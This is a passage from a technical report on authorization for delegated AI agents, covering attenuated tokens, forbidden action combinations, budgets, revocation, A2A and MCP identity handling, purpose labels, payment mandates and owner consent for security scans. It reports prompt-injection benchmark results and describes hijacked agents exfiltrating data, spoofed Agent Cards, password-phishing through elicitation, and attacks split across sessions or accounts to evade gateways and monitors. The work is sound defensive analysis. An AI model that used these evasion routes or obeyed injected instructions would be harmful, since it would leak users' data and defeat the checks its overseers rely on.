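Verifying a three-level AgentCap chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds. Suresh and Gao also tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. The AgentDojo results are weak evidence for attenuation, since AgentCap also checks where sensitive values such as a payment recipient came from. In controlled scenarios that tested delegation directly, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

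### Permitted actions that do harm together

Even if every token in the chain obeys the subset rule, a hijacked agent can still combine permitted steps, for instance by emailing a confidential document to a stranger. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, responds with "composition closure", a list of action types that an agent may not combine in one session. A scope then has four parts: resources R, actions A, classes of data D and forbidden combinations X. When authority passes from one agent to another, the new scope is

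(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiving agent keeps only the permissions found in both scopes but inherits every prohibition found in either. A gateway outside the model records which types of action the session has used and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair of types. Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can then cause a prohibited outcome, if every such outcome requires at least one forbidden pair and the gateway checks actions one at a time.

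The first condition is hard to meet. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of hostile instructions, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair. The list also cannot prevent harm from a single permitted action, and 60.4% of the benchmark's 510 direct-harm attacks still succeeded.

The gateway adds 0.24 milliseconds or less to 99% of decisions. Its larger drawback is that agents complete fewer user tasks. Across 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could.

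An attacker can also spread the steps over several sessions. In one of Muruaga's tests, the attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another. The gateway allowed both because it keeps no memory across sessions.

### Budgets that two agents could both spend

Suppose Ana's company pays for each scan and allows the planner 100 scans. The planner gives each of two scanning agents a token with a limit of 100. Neither limit exceeds the planner's, but together the agents can order 200 scans. Prakash's protocol allows this because it treats a budget as a ceiling on each token and leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. Asor likewise leaves the issuer to limit how many children a token has.

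The planner could give each agent 50 instead, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when messages are lost. In their example, a coordinator is allowed two paid requests and gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its request. A sends its request, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's request to B. B uses that one too, and then A's original request goes through, so the workers have made three paid requests on a budget of two.

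Zhu and Wang's remedy gives every unit exactly one owner and never refunds it merely because time has passed. An agent reserves a unit before it sends a request. The unit remains charged until there is authenticated proof that the action did or did not happen. If no proof ever arrives, the system can retire the unit but not reuse it. At every moment the ledger must balance:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

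Quarantined units belong to requests whose outcome is unknown. The drawback is that some of the budget may sit idle or be lost. If two agents lose contact, each can spend only the units set aside for it beforehand, because neither can tell whether the other has used a shared unit. Zhu and Wang checked the design with bounded model checking, which explores every sequence of events up to a set size, and with two processes that they deliberately crashed, but they have not tested it in production.

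### Revocation

If Ana cancels the test at 10:20, the scanning agent's token remains valid for another 40 minutes and the planner's until 18:00. Narrowing a token for a subagent does nothing to the wider token it came from, so an attacker who takes over the planner still has all six combinations of action and host. The designs differ in how, and whether, the company can end a permission early:

| Design | How a permission can end before it expires |
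|---|---|
| Birgisson and colleagues | The service deletes the key behind the macaroon, or a caveat requires fresh proof from a third party |
| Prakash | No working method in the first version, which relies on lifetimes under an hour |
| Asor | The service consults a stored list of revoked tokens |
| Li and colleagues | The authorization server can revoke tokens, but the draft doesn't define how services find out |
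| Suresh and Gao | The gateway checks every hop for revocation at each call |

Presenting the whole chain helps because, under Asor's rules, the scanner service receives the planner's token as well as the scanning agent's and must refuse the request if either is on the list.

A service can only act on the copy of the revocation list it has. If it downloads a new copy every 15 minutes, a revoked token may work for up to 15 minutes more. A service that asks the issuer about every request avoids this delay but gives up offline verification, which was the reason for putting the chain in the token. Asor's answer is to keep lifetimes short, from seconds to minutes for the last tokens in a chain, which suits a port scan better than a task that runs overnight.

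Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that a token's contents cannot adapt after issuance. They instead store delegations and their limits in a shared graph that the authorization system consults when an agent acts. Removing Ana's delegation to the planner from the graph would cut off every agent that depended on it at that agent's next check. However, the scanner firm would need to access the company's graph, or get an answer from it, for every scan.

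## What do the protocols that connect agents and tools carry today?

A narrow token helps the scanner firm only if the software between Ana and the scanner delivers it. That software commonly uses two protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A) between agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between an agent and its tools. In Ana's chain, the planner could send the scan to the scanning agent over A2A, and the scanning agent could call the port scanner over MCP.

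*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) finds that both protocols standardise coarse scopes and the authentication of endpoints, the programs at either end of a connection. Ana is at neither end of the connection to the scanner. Either protocol can carry a token that names her, but neither requires one.

### Agent Cards

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* describes A2A as a standard for communication between "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems". An opaque agent does not reveal its internal workings to other agents. This lets companies keep their methods private, but the scanning agent's only information about a task's origin is what the planner sends.

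A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Each agent publishes a file called an Agent Card at a standard web address, and other agents read it before they make contact. *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the data formats it handles. The fields for signatures and for security schemes, which tell callers how to authenticate, are optional.

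The planner reads the card before it has any reason to trust the scanning agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to an open-source agent framework, explains that someone who altered or replaced the card could send the planner's calls to another host, remove an authentication requirement, or advertise abilities the agent lacks. An attacker who redirected the calls could collect the address of Ana's web server and any bearer token the planner sent.

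A signature on the card guards against this. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed field order and spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. It then signs those bytes. The signature's header identifies the key and can include a URL where the client can download it. The client rebuilds the canonical form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

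A false card can pass that check if an attacker signs it with a new key and puts the key's address in the header. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore calls for a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when a signer revokes a key or card. AG2's software also has separate options for signing and checking, so a company can sign every card while its own planner does not check signatures.

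Even a card that passes every check identifies only the agent that will receive the work. The publisher writes one card for all callers, so the card contains nothing about Ana.

### What the second agent learns about Ana

A2A authenticates callers with existing web methods. According to cybersecurity-notes' *A2A*, the caller puts its credential in the header of each web request rather than in the message to the agent, and the receiving server should check every request. The protocol does not cover how the caller obtains the credential.

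This choice determines whether Ana's identity is passed on at the first handover. Tyk's *A2A protocol*, a guide from a company that sells API management software, includes a sample card for an agent that reads flight schedules and books flights. The card specifies OAuth's client credentials method, in which a program logs in as itself and no user takes part. If Ana's company sets up the scanning agent the same way, the token will identify the planner, and the scanning agent will have no verified information about Ana.

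The company could instead issue a token through Token Exchange, with Ana as the subject and the planner as the actor. A2A would carry it in the same header. Two companies can therefore both use A2A correctly and have different records of who asked for the work.

A2A does let agents working toward the same objective label their messages with a shared context identifier, as Parisa Foroughi pointed out at an IETF session in July 2026, according to the IETF's draft minutes (2026). The company could use this identifier to find all the messages in Ana's test, but it doesn't grant permission to do anything. Ted Hardie argued at the same session that tokens linking work to a mission should be kept separate from tokens authorizing an action.

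### MCP and the ban on passing tokens through

Anthropic introduced MCP, which is now an open, vendor-neutral specification. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software connects as a client, requests a list of the tools and sends calls to them.

Zou and colleagues write that MCP's core specification defines no identity for agents, no mutual authentication between them and no authorization rules beyond the security of the connection. The last point understates what is available, because MCP also has an optional authorization specification based on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth 2.0.

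The June 2025 edition of that specification restricts where a token may go. An MCP server must reject any token issued for another service. It is also banned from token passthrough, which means forwarding a token it received to another service. It must use a separate token for that call.

Suppose the planner sends the scanning agent a token that names Ana and has the scanning agent as its audience. The scanning agent can't present that token to the port scanner's MCP server, so it needs a new one. If the MCP server calls a separate service to send the probes, it needs another token for that call.

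These rules improve security. If several services accepted the same token, a thief who stole it from one could use it at all of them, and a service could not tell whether the issuer had meant the presenter to reach it. But the rules also stop programs from passing on the same token, which would be the simplest way to carry Ana's identity. Each new token must now include her name. Token Exchange can do this, but MCP does not require it. If the MCP server calls the probing service with the scanner firm's own API key, that service's log will show only the scanner firm.

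| Step in Ana's task | What the receiver can verify | Does Ana's identity survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in to the planner | The company's ID token | Yes |
| The planner sends the task over A2A | The token in the request header | Only if the company issues the token on her behalf |
| The scanning agent calls the scanner's MCP server | A token addressed to that server | Only if the new token includes her |
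| The MCP server calls the probing service | A separate token or key | Only if the scanner firm includes her again |

The permission itself can also be too narrow for a call that crosses a boundary. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to access a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to anyone else. Likewise, Ana may be allowed to have the web server tested but not to disclose its address and open ports to an outside firm. The call to the scanner both starts the test and discloses those details.

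MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask a person for more input during a task. The scanning agent could use it to ask Ana which of two addresses she meant. NIST notes that an agent could also use it to ask for her password and then impersonate her, and that MCP warns against using elicitation to request sensitive information.

### Attempts to add the missing identity

According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data formats, an agent can declare extensions to the protocol, each with a unique address, and can require clients to understand and comply with them. The scanning agent could therefore require an extension that carries information about the principal and refuse to work for any planner that doesn't supply it.

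Secure Passport, a sample extension from the A2A project, lets the calling agent attach context about its current state, such as a user's preferences, and includes a field for a signature. The planner could add Ana's name and sign it, but the signature would prove only that the planner wrote the name. That is weaker evidence than a token from the login server Ana used. An attacker who had taken over the planner could add any employee's name and sign it.

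In SAGA, a research design, users register their agents in a central registry and set rules for which other agents may contact them. Zhou and Zhang note that SAGA separates permission to make contact from authorization of the requests that follow. Someone investigating a scan could look up who registered the planner, which works well for a personal agent. But in Ana's company, an administrator might have registered one planner for hundreds of employees, and the registration would not show which of them ordered the scan.

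InterSAGE, the design by Zou and colleagues, is broader, with layers for identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. It runs alongside A2A and MCP. Its foundation is an Agent Identity Card, which binds four facts about an agent: its developer, its code package, its operator and the context it runs in. Each fact has its own verifiable signature, so an attacker who broke into the systems of Ana's company could not pass off altered code as the original developer's.

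In InterSAGE's discovery layer, the distributor of each skill and the provider of each tool sign separate credentials tied to the scanning agent. The planner can therefore check that the agent holds a skill and has permission to use it before sending any work. In A2A, a signed Agent Card shows only that the description of the agent's skills came from its publisher.

The accountability layer records each action in a hash chain, a log in which every entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes are detectable. Each entry is signed with the agent's key, which the operating system's kernel protects. Zou and colleagues chose this design after their earlier one, BlockA2A, relied on a blockchain, which added delays and fees and required all participants to share a ledger.

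The four facts on the Agent Identity Card do not include who set the task. In Ana's case, the operator is her company, so the card would let the scanner firm verify that the company is responsible for the agent. To connect the scan to Ana, the company would still need a token or log entry that names her.

### When two organisations have never dealt with each other

So far, Ana's company and the scanner firm have had a contract and known each other's keys. But if the usual scanner is offline, the scanning agent might find another service, run by a firm that has never heard of the company. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, lists what that firm would need in order to decide whether to accept the agent's request. The draft deliberately proposes no mechanism for meeting these requirements.

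Reece splits the problem of trust in two. The new firm must first get the company's public key, which is a technical task because the company can publish the key through infrastructure that either party joins independently. The firm must also establish that the key belongs to the real company and not to someone who registered a similar name. According to Reece, no mechanism can remove this second problem. Somebody has to first link a key to an organisation by some other means, such as a contract or an official register.

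Once the firm has accepted the company's key, the two need not establish that first link again, because the company can sign each replacement key with the previous one. A firm can also require more certainty for riskier work. It might list a server's open ports for a company it has just met, but require a contract before testing the server for flaws.

Reece's draft has ten requirements. Seven of them bear directly on Ana's request:

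| Requirement | What it would mean for the new scanner firm |
|---|---|
| Recursive attenuation | It can verify that no agent passed on more authority than it had |
| No runtime callback | It can decide without contacting Ana's company during the request |
| Principal binding | It can verify that no agent replaced Ana with someone else |
| Dual-axis authorization | It allows the scan only if the agent may scan and Ana is entitled to have this server scanned |
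| Bounded revocation | It can refuse when its list of revoked permissions is too old |
| Composable audit | It can combine its records with the company's to reconstruct the chain |
| Human authorization at execution | For marked actions, it can verify a person's approval of that exact action |

The rule against callbacks exists because contacting the company adds delay, makes the scan depend on the company's systems, and lets the company see every time and place its agent uses its authority. The drawback, as with Asor's tokens, is slower revocation. Reece asks only that the firm know how old its information is.

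Dual-axis authorization is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, which let the contractor have the payroll server scanned. Giving the agent all of the user's permissions would create a different danger, because anyone who took over the agent would have them too. Reece therefore requires that both the agent's permissions and the user's allow the action. The draft doesn't settle how a foreign firm would find out what Ana is entitled to, information her company may regard as confidential.

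For high-risk actions, the requirement for human approval must travel with the delegated authority, and no agent along the way may remove it. The approval must cover the action's details and target, and it works only once. A service that does not recognise the marking for this requirement must refuse the action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a research system with a similar aim, in which a custodian holds the user's credentials, checks that the user approved a standard description of the operation, and then performs exactly that operation. Reece cautions that a signed approval can prove which text someone committed to, but not what they saw or understood, and this limit applies to both designs.

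All of these protections work only if the agent has no other way to access the resource. If the scanning agent also has Ana's password, it can log in as her without presenting the delegation chain.

According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets a firm verify a delegation chain locally and also supports revocation and audit across organisations. Some tokens designed for agents come close to providing attenuation and principal binding, but Asor's, for example, assumes the service already trusts the first key.

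### How widely agents use these protections

Zou and colleagues cite third-party surveys that put downloads of MCP's software development kits at more than 97 million a month in early 2026. This shows that MCP is popular with developers, but one company's automated systems can download the same kit many times, and the figure doesn't measure how many servers require authentication. They also cite a report of more than 30,000 internet-exposed instances of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An exposed agent may still require a login, so this figure doesn't measure how many lack authentication either.

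To measure how many public servers require authentication, a scan would have to try using them without a credential. The scan would not show how many organisations can trace an agent's action to a person, because that evidence is in their internal logs. A company may require a token for every call and still be unable to trace an action to Ana if all its agents log in under their own names.

### The position of NIST and the IETF

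NIST wants companies to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the identity of the user or system that operates it. For agents inside companies, it considers existing standards a good starting point, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs a verifiable identity. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

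NIST is also wary of asking people to approve everything. Attackers sometimes send a user repeated login prompts until the user accepts one to make them stop, and NIST expects people to develop the same habit if agents send them too many requests. If Ana clicks "allow" forty times a day, her approval of the scan is poor evidence that she considered it.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST is using them to set the scope of a demonstration project that would apply existing and emerging standards to working agent systems. It also plans more blog posts, an online resource hub and formal publications. In August, NIST still described the project's results as still to come, so companies that deploy agents now have to choose among the standards themselves.

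At the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, a session called agentproto considered whether to form a working group on communication between agents. In non-binding shows of hands, participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38. The chairs also asked who would work on the protocols, and 137 people volunteered to write or review drafts, but only 42 were willing to implement them.

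The proposed group would not have designed the missing identity layer in any case. The IETF's slides for the session left agent identity to WIMSE, a working group on identity for programs that run across several systems, and authorization to the OAuth group. They left A2A and MCP to the Linux Foundation, which the IETF can coordinate with but not direct. No single organization is therefore responsible for the proposal to carry Ana's identity through an A2A handover and then an MCP call.

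The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on agent identity at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. (There was also a meeting there on AUDIT, a proposal on audit trails that predates the Vienna session.) Flanagan reports that the two groups examined an ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers, which may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If Ana's company runs fifty copies of the scanning agent under one identifier, the scanner firm cannot tell which copy sent a request, and an investigator would need to know that if they suspected an attacker had taken over one copy.

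Participants in Vienna had also disagreed about what agents should pass on. Stephen Farrell warned that the authorization information was very complicated and that nobody had yet shown how to handle it safely. Naveed Ihsanullah was concerned about what remains after sessions end and credentials expire, because an audit is worthwhile only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent. Nicholas Jones, by contrast, suggested that a request crossing into another organisation should carry trust in its declared intent but, for privacy, need not carry the requester's identity.

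## Can a task's purpose be declared in a form that others can check?

Nicholas Jones's suggestion works only if the receiving organisation can check a task's declared purpose. A declared purpose is a statement of what the task is for, attached to the task itself. In Ana's chain, it might be "security test for the server's owner".

Anyone can type those words. If the company's login server puts them in a token and signs it, the signature shows the scanner service that the company vouched for exactly this wording, but not that the wording is true. Ana might intend to sell the list of open ports, or might decide to do so a week after the scan, and the signature would be valid either way. If the statement turns out to be false, the signature at least ties the company to it. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were testing security, but no signature tied anyone to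 that claim.

Software can't inspect a motive, so practical designs replace it with something a program can compare, such as a category, a set of fields or a price.

### Purposes as labels on data

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) starts from the observation that a privacy policy mainly concerns what a company uses data for, whereas ordinary access control concerns which user does what. Byun and Li published a journal article under the same title in 2008.

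The 2004 design gives each piece of data a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. All purposes belong to a tree. "General purpose" is at the top, marketing is one of the branches, and marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing. Users add a purpose to each query, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`. The database releases the data only if the access purpose AP meets both of these conditions:

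AP ∈ Allowed\* and AP ∉ Prohibited\*

Allowed\* contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. Prohibited\* contains the prohibited purposes, everything below them and everything above them. Suppose a customer agrees to any use except third-party marketing. A query for administration succeeds, but a query for marketing fails because marketing includes third-party marketing.

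The comparison is exact, but the user types in one of its inputs. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that this requires complete trust in the users and discuss two alternatives. A company could register each application with a purpose, which works for a program with one narrow job but not for one that uses data in several ways. The system could instead infer the purpose from the circumstances. For example, if an employee in the shipping department uses a particular application to look up a customer's address during business hours, the purpose is presumably shipping. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011) went further in this direction in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, verifying the access purpose against attributes of the user and the context.

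Neither alternative suits Ana's planner. It handles many kinds of task, so the company can't register it under one purpose, and it has no department or working hours that would suggest one. The obvious remaining source is the planner's own description of what it is doing. Surapani and colleagues warn that an access decision may then depend on information produced by the model it is supposed to govern.

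### Purposes as structured requests

OAuth's ordinary scopes are short labels with no room for details. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an IETF standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured objects. In its main example, a program requests permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and includes the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and asks for consent, then makes the approved version available to the service that carries out the payment.

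Every object must have a type, which determines the other fields it may contain. The server must refuse any type or field it doesn't recognize, so an agent can't add a sentence of explanation. An object that contains several lists covers every combination of their values. If Ana's planner asked for two hosts and two kinds of test in one object, it would receive all four combinations. To get only port listing on one host and only flaw testing on the other, it would have to send two objects.

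One example in the standard, drawn from the Norwegian health system, does include a purpose. A physical therapist wants to read a patient's records at another institution. The request identifies the patient, the therapist's profession and the hospital department, and has a field called `reason_for_request` with the value "Clinical treatment". The server authenticates the therapist and approves access under its policies, without the patient taking part. It could check the therapist's profession against a staff register. But "Clinical treatment" is only text, and the server would need some other record to check it, such as an appointment between this therapist and this patient.

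The standard also leaves the meaning of most fields to each service, so, as Lodderstedt and colleagues note, there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests and determine which would grant more access. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. A subagent that meets an unfamiliar service may not know which fields to send. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes letting programs look up descriptions of the types, so that developers need not agree on them beforehand. That would help an agent fill in the fields as the service expects, but it would not affect whether the information it enters is true.

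### Why payments are easier

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates to show that a user authorized an agent's purchase. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that Google had contributed AP2 to the alliance and that Mastercard had made a similar contribution called Verifiable Intent.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, and she won't be available to approve the purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the process works roughly as follows:

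1. The shopping agent drafts "open" mandates, which set out the conditions for the purchase and the payment.
2. A trusted surface, which must run ordinary code and not a language model, shows Ana the conditions and obtains her signed approval. The mandates include the agent's public key.
3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
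4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, each containing a hash of the merchant's checkout.
5. The merchant compares the checkout with Ana's conditions, and the firm that supplies the payment credential does the same for the payment.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets exact rules for conditions that limit the merchant, items, amount, total budget and date. In one example, the user permits one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket fails the check if it contains both colours of shoe or no socks.

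A program can compare the amount, payee and items in the mandate with those in the purchase and reach a definite answer. The merchant doesn't need to know whether the shoes are a gift. The merchant and the payment firms, which have money at stake, verify the mandates before the sale goes through. When an agent asks for a port scan, the scanner firm can just as easily compare the host and the method with a token. But the server's owner, who is most likely to suffer from a wrongful scan, has no part in the exchange.

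Some of what a shopper wants still falls outside the mandate. In the documentation's example, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price fit AP2's defined conditions, but "close to the main stage" does not. Someone has to turn it into a list of acceptable tickets or define a new type of condition with its own rule. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm.

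In one permitted arrangement, the company behind the agent signs the mandate with its own key after the user approves. The mandate then proves that the company vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with the user's own key.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* suggests that the same model could later apply beyond payments. But version 0.2 leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it would not cover the planner's handover to the scanning agent even if someone wrote a mandate for port scans.

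### Turning a sentence into rules

People usually give agents a goal in ordinary language, without a list of conditions. Several research systems try to derive the conditions automatically. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, which writes a policy using only context that its designers have marked as trusted, and DRIFT, which predicts the sequence of tool calls and their permitted parameters and can revise the prediction during the task. A third system, Task Shield, checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang point out that this check tests relevance and does not grant permission. Scanning a supplier's server might be highly relevant to the security of Ana's company, but that doesn't give Ana the right to order it.

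*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes turning the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the set of tools an agent may use. If Ana asks for a port scan, the agent could not send email during that task, even if it is normally allowed to. The certificate governs individual actions and does not prove that later uses of the data will fit the purpose. It could help stop the agent from sending the scan results to a stranger, but it cannot restrict what Ana does with them once she has them.

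In Muruaga's design, whoever starts the session declares the session's intent in advance, so the model doesn't infer it. The declaration contains a statement of the objective, patterns for the permitted resources, the permitted actions and a list of forbidden resources. It can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. A company can set the gateway to block an action outside the declared intent, or to allow it and record the deviation. The gateway matches actions and resources against the lists, so an attacker gains nothing by writing a more persuasive objective. But if the lists are too broad, the gateway will allow actions that the objective doesn't require.

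A mistake can therefore enter when a person or a model translates the goal into lists. Surapani and colleagues raise this concern about PAuth, a system that divides a request in ordinary language into parts and derives a narrow permission for each. The division may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt can ask for more than the user meant. They leave open how to state a task's scope precisely enough for machines to understand and in a form that users can comprehend. Three ways of describing Ana's task illustrate the difficulty:

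| Description | Can Ana judge it? | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that our web server is safe | Yes | No |
| List the open ports on the web server before 11:00 | Probably | Yes, if both companies define "list ports" in the same way |
| Send TCP SYN probes to ports 1–65535 at 203.0.113.10, at most 500 a second | Only if she knows networking | Yes |

The middle description is a reasonable compromise for one scan. It works less well for the whole test, because the planner decides what to do next after seeing which ports are open. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents can come up with actions that nobody listed in a scope, and that limiting which resources they may touch is more practical. Under that approach, Ana would name the server and leave the methods fairly open. The rule would be easy to understand but would also permit a test that crashes the server.

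### Consent from the owner of the target

Purpose matters less in security testing because the same port scan can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the server's owner agreed to it. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, a person's access is unauthorized if they are not entitled to control access and do not have consent from someone who is. A requester who doesn't own the server cannot give that consent, however well they prove their identity.

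The scanner firm can therefore ask for the owner's signature instead of Ana's reasons. In her case the owner is her own company, but the person who can consent is probably the head of the team that runs the server, and the login server may know only that Ana is an employee. The team could sign a credential of its own. This invented example uses the structure of a rich authorization request:

```
{
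  "iss": "company.example",
  "aud": "scanner.example",
  "nbf": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796148000,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://scanner.example/security-test",
    "hosts": ["www.company.example"],
    "addresses": ["203.0.113.10"],
    "actions": ["list-ports"],
    "report_to": "ana@company.example"
  }]
}
```

It permits a port listing of one host at one numeric address, between 10:00 and 18:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. A full version would also be tied to the scanning agent's key. The scanner service would then make these checks:

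1. Obtain the owner's public key from a place that only someone in control of the host can change.
2. Verify the signature with that key.
3. Compare the requested host, method and time with the credential.
4. Confirm that the host's name still leads to the listed address, and scan only that address.

If the contractor from the confused deputy example asked for a scan of the payroll server, the request would fail at the third check, regardless of the scanning agent's standing permissions. The credential would show whether the scan is legitimate without proving why anyone wants it. The scan would still be legitimate even if Ana hoped to embarrass a colleague who configured the server badly. She might misuse the results, and the company accepts that risk when it names her as the recipient.

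### Existing forms of consent

Parts of this arrangement are already common. Before a certificate authority such as Let's Encrypt issues a certificate for a website, it checks that the applicant controls the domain name. The applicant shows this by putting a file with a specified value on the web server or adding a record to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. Automated testing services such as Detectify use similar checks before they scan a customer's site. The check establishes control of the domain but not which tests the owner accepts, so the customer's settings and the contract have to specify those.

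Cloud providers have published rules about the methods customers may use in testing. Amazon Web Services lets customers test their own resources on listed services without asking first, but prohibits techniques such as flooding a server with requests. In 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring customers to get approval before testing their own Azure resources. Its rules also forbid tests that overload systems or reach other customers' data.

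Bug-bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders who report flaws, are the closest match. A programme's public scope lists the systems that researchers may test and usually the methods they must avoid. The target's owner writes the scope, so an agent can learn from it what the owner permits. However, the scope is generally a web page addressed to everyone, and the agent has to interpret its wording. Publishing the same scope as signed fields would remove most of that guesswork.

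### Objections and replies

A company that controls a domain doesn't always own everything under it. For example, shop.company.example may point to servers that a separate firm runs for Ana's company. Ana's company would pass a DNS check because it controls the DNS record, but it may have no right to permit a scan of the other firm's machines. Listing each host separately in the credential, and excluding blanket entries such as "all names under company.example", can avoid part of this problem. To scan the shop, the scanner firm would also need the other firm's signature.

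The same difficulty arises when the company runs the server but rents the hardware. The cloud provider's public rules can serve as a second consent, and the scanner service would use only methods that both the owner and the provider allow. Cheap web hosting is harder, because hundreds of customers' sites may share one address. A port scan would affect all of them, and no single customer can agree on behalf of the rest. The hosting firm would have to sign, or the service could limit itself to web requests for the one site whose owner agreed.

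An attacker might also fake ownership by registering a lookalike domain and pointing it at a victim's server. A check based on a DNS record would pass because the attacker controls the domain, even though they don't control the server. The scanner service can guard against this by requiring a file on the server at the listed address, where the attacker has no access. An attacker who has broken into the server could create the file, but would learn comparatively little from a port scan of a machine they already control. Someone who diverts internet traffic could also answer the check in the server's place. Certificate authorities deal with this by checking from several locations, and scanner firms could do the same.

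The scanner firm cannot use a file or a public DNS record to check who owns some targets. The payroll server, for example, may be reachable only inside the company, at a private address such as 10.0.0.5 that thousands of other companies also use. The company can instead sign with a key that the firm obtained when they agreed their contract, and a scanner installed inside the network can verify the signature offline. The firm must still trust the company's claim that it owns the machine, which is a moderate risk on a network where most machines belong to the company but suppliers may also have equipment.

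Consent can cover only work aimed at an identifiable target. Ana's planner might send four prompts, and two of them, to look up known flaws and to write a program that checks for one, need not mention any server. A model that receives one of those two prompts can't identify an owner to ask for consent, which is one reason some AI providers run their own programmes to verify defenders.

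## Could linked records show that scattered requests belong to one task?

A prompt that asks a model to look up a known flaw reads the same whether it came from Ana's planner or an intruder's. It is more informative when seen alongside the port scan and the request for a test program that came from the same planner. If all the requests in a task had the same identifier, the provider (the company that runs the model) could judge them together.

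### How weak clues add up

Suppose a task consists of 30 requests, each 1.3 times as likely to appear in an attack as in honest work. The figures are invented, but a request with a ratio of 1.3 would worry nobody by itself. If the requests are independent clues, an observer who sees all of them can multiply the ratios:

1.3³⁰ ≈ 2,600

Together, the requests are about 2,600 times as likely under an attack as under honest work. An intruder who spreads them over ten accounts leaves three on each. If nobody can link the accounts, the evidence on each one comes to only

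1.3³ ≈ 2.2

The provider's best response to a ratio of 2,600 depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 100,000 is an attack, the odds after all 30 requests are still about 38 to 1 that the task is legitimate. Those odds would justify review by a person, but automatically blocking every such task would mostly block honest customers. It would take 44 requests to reach even odds. With only three requests on an account, the odds are about 45,000 to 1 that the work is legitimate, so no one would review it.

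The result depends heavily on the ratio and on whether the requests are independent. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.3, the same 30 requests give about 17 to 1. If the ratio is 1.3 but the 30 requests are really six clues that each appear five times, the total is about 4.8 to 1.

The identifier must also group the right requests. If a whole security team works through one account, requests from dozens of unrelated jobs share one identifier. Everyday requests should offset the suspicious ones, because they are more likely in honest work and so have ratios below 1. But a monitor that counts only the suspicious requests loses that offset, and may eventually flag anyone who works a lot.

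A harder problem is that "honest work" includes Ana's authorized security test, which consists of much the same requests as an attack. If the observer compares an attack with such a test instead of with everyday programming, each request's ratio is close to 1, and multiplying 30 such ratios gives little evidence either way. Linking the requests can show that together they probe somebody's server, but the provider needs other evidence, such as the owner's signed consent, to find out whether the owner agreed.

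An intruder who opens ten accounts may receive ten identifiers. The provider then needs an identifier shared by all of a person's or organisation's accounts, or some other way to connect the accounts.

### Monitoring across requests

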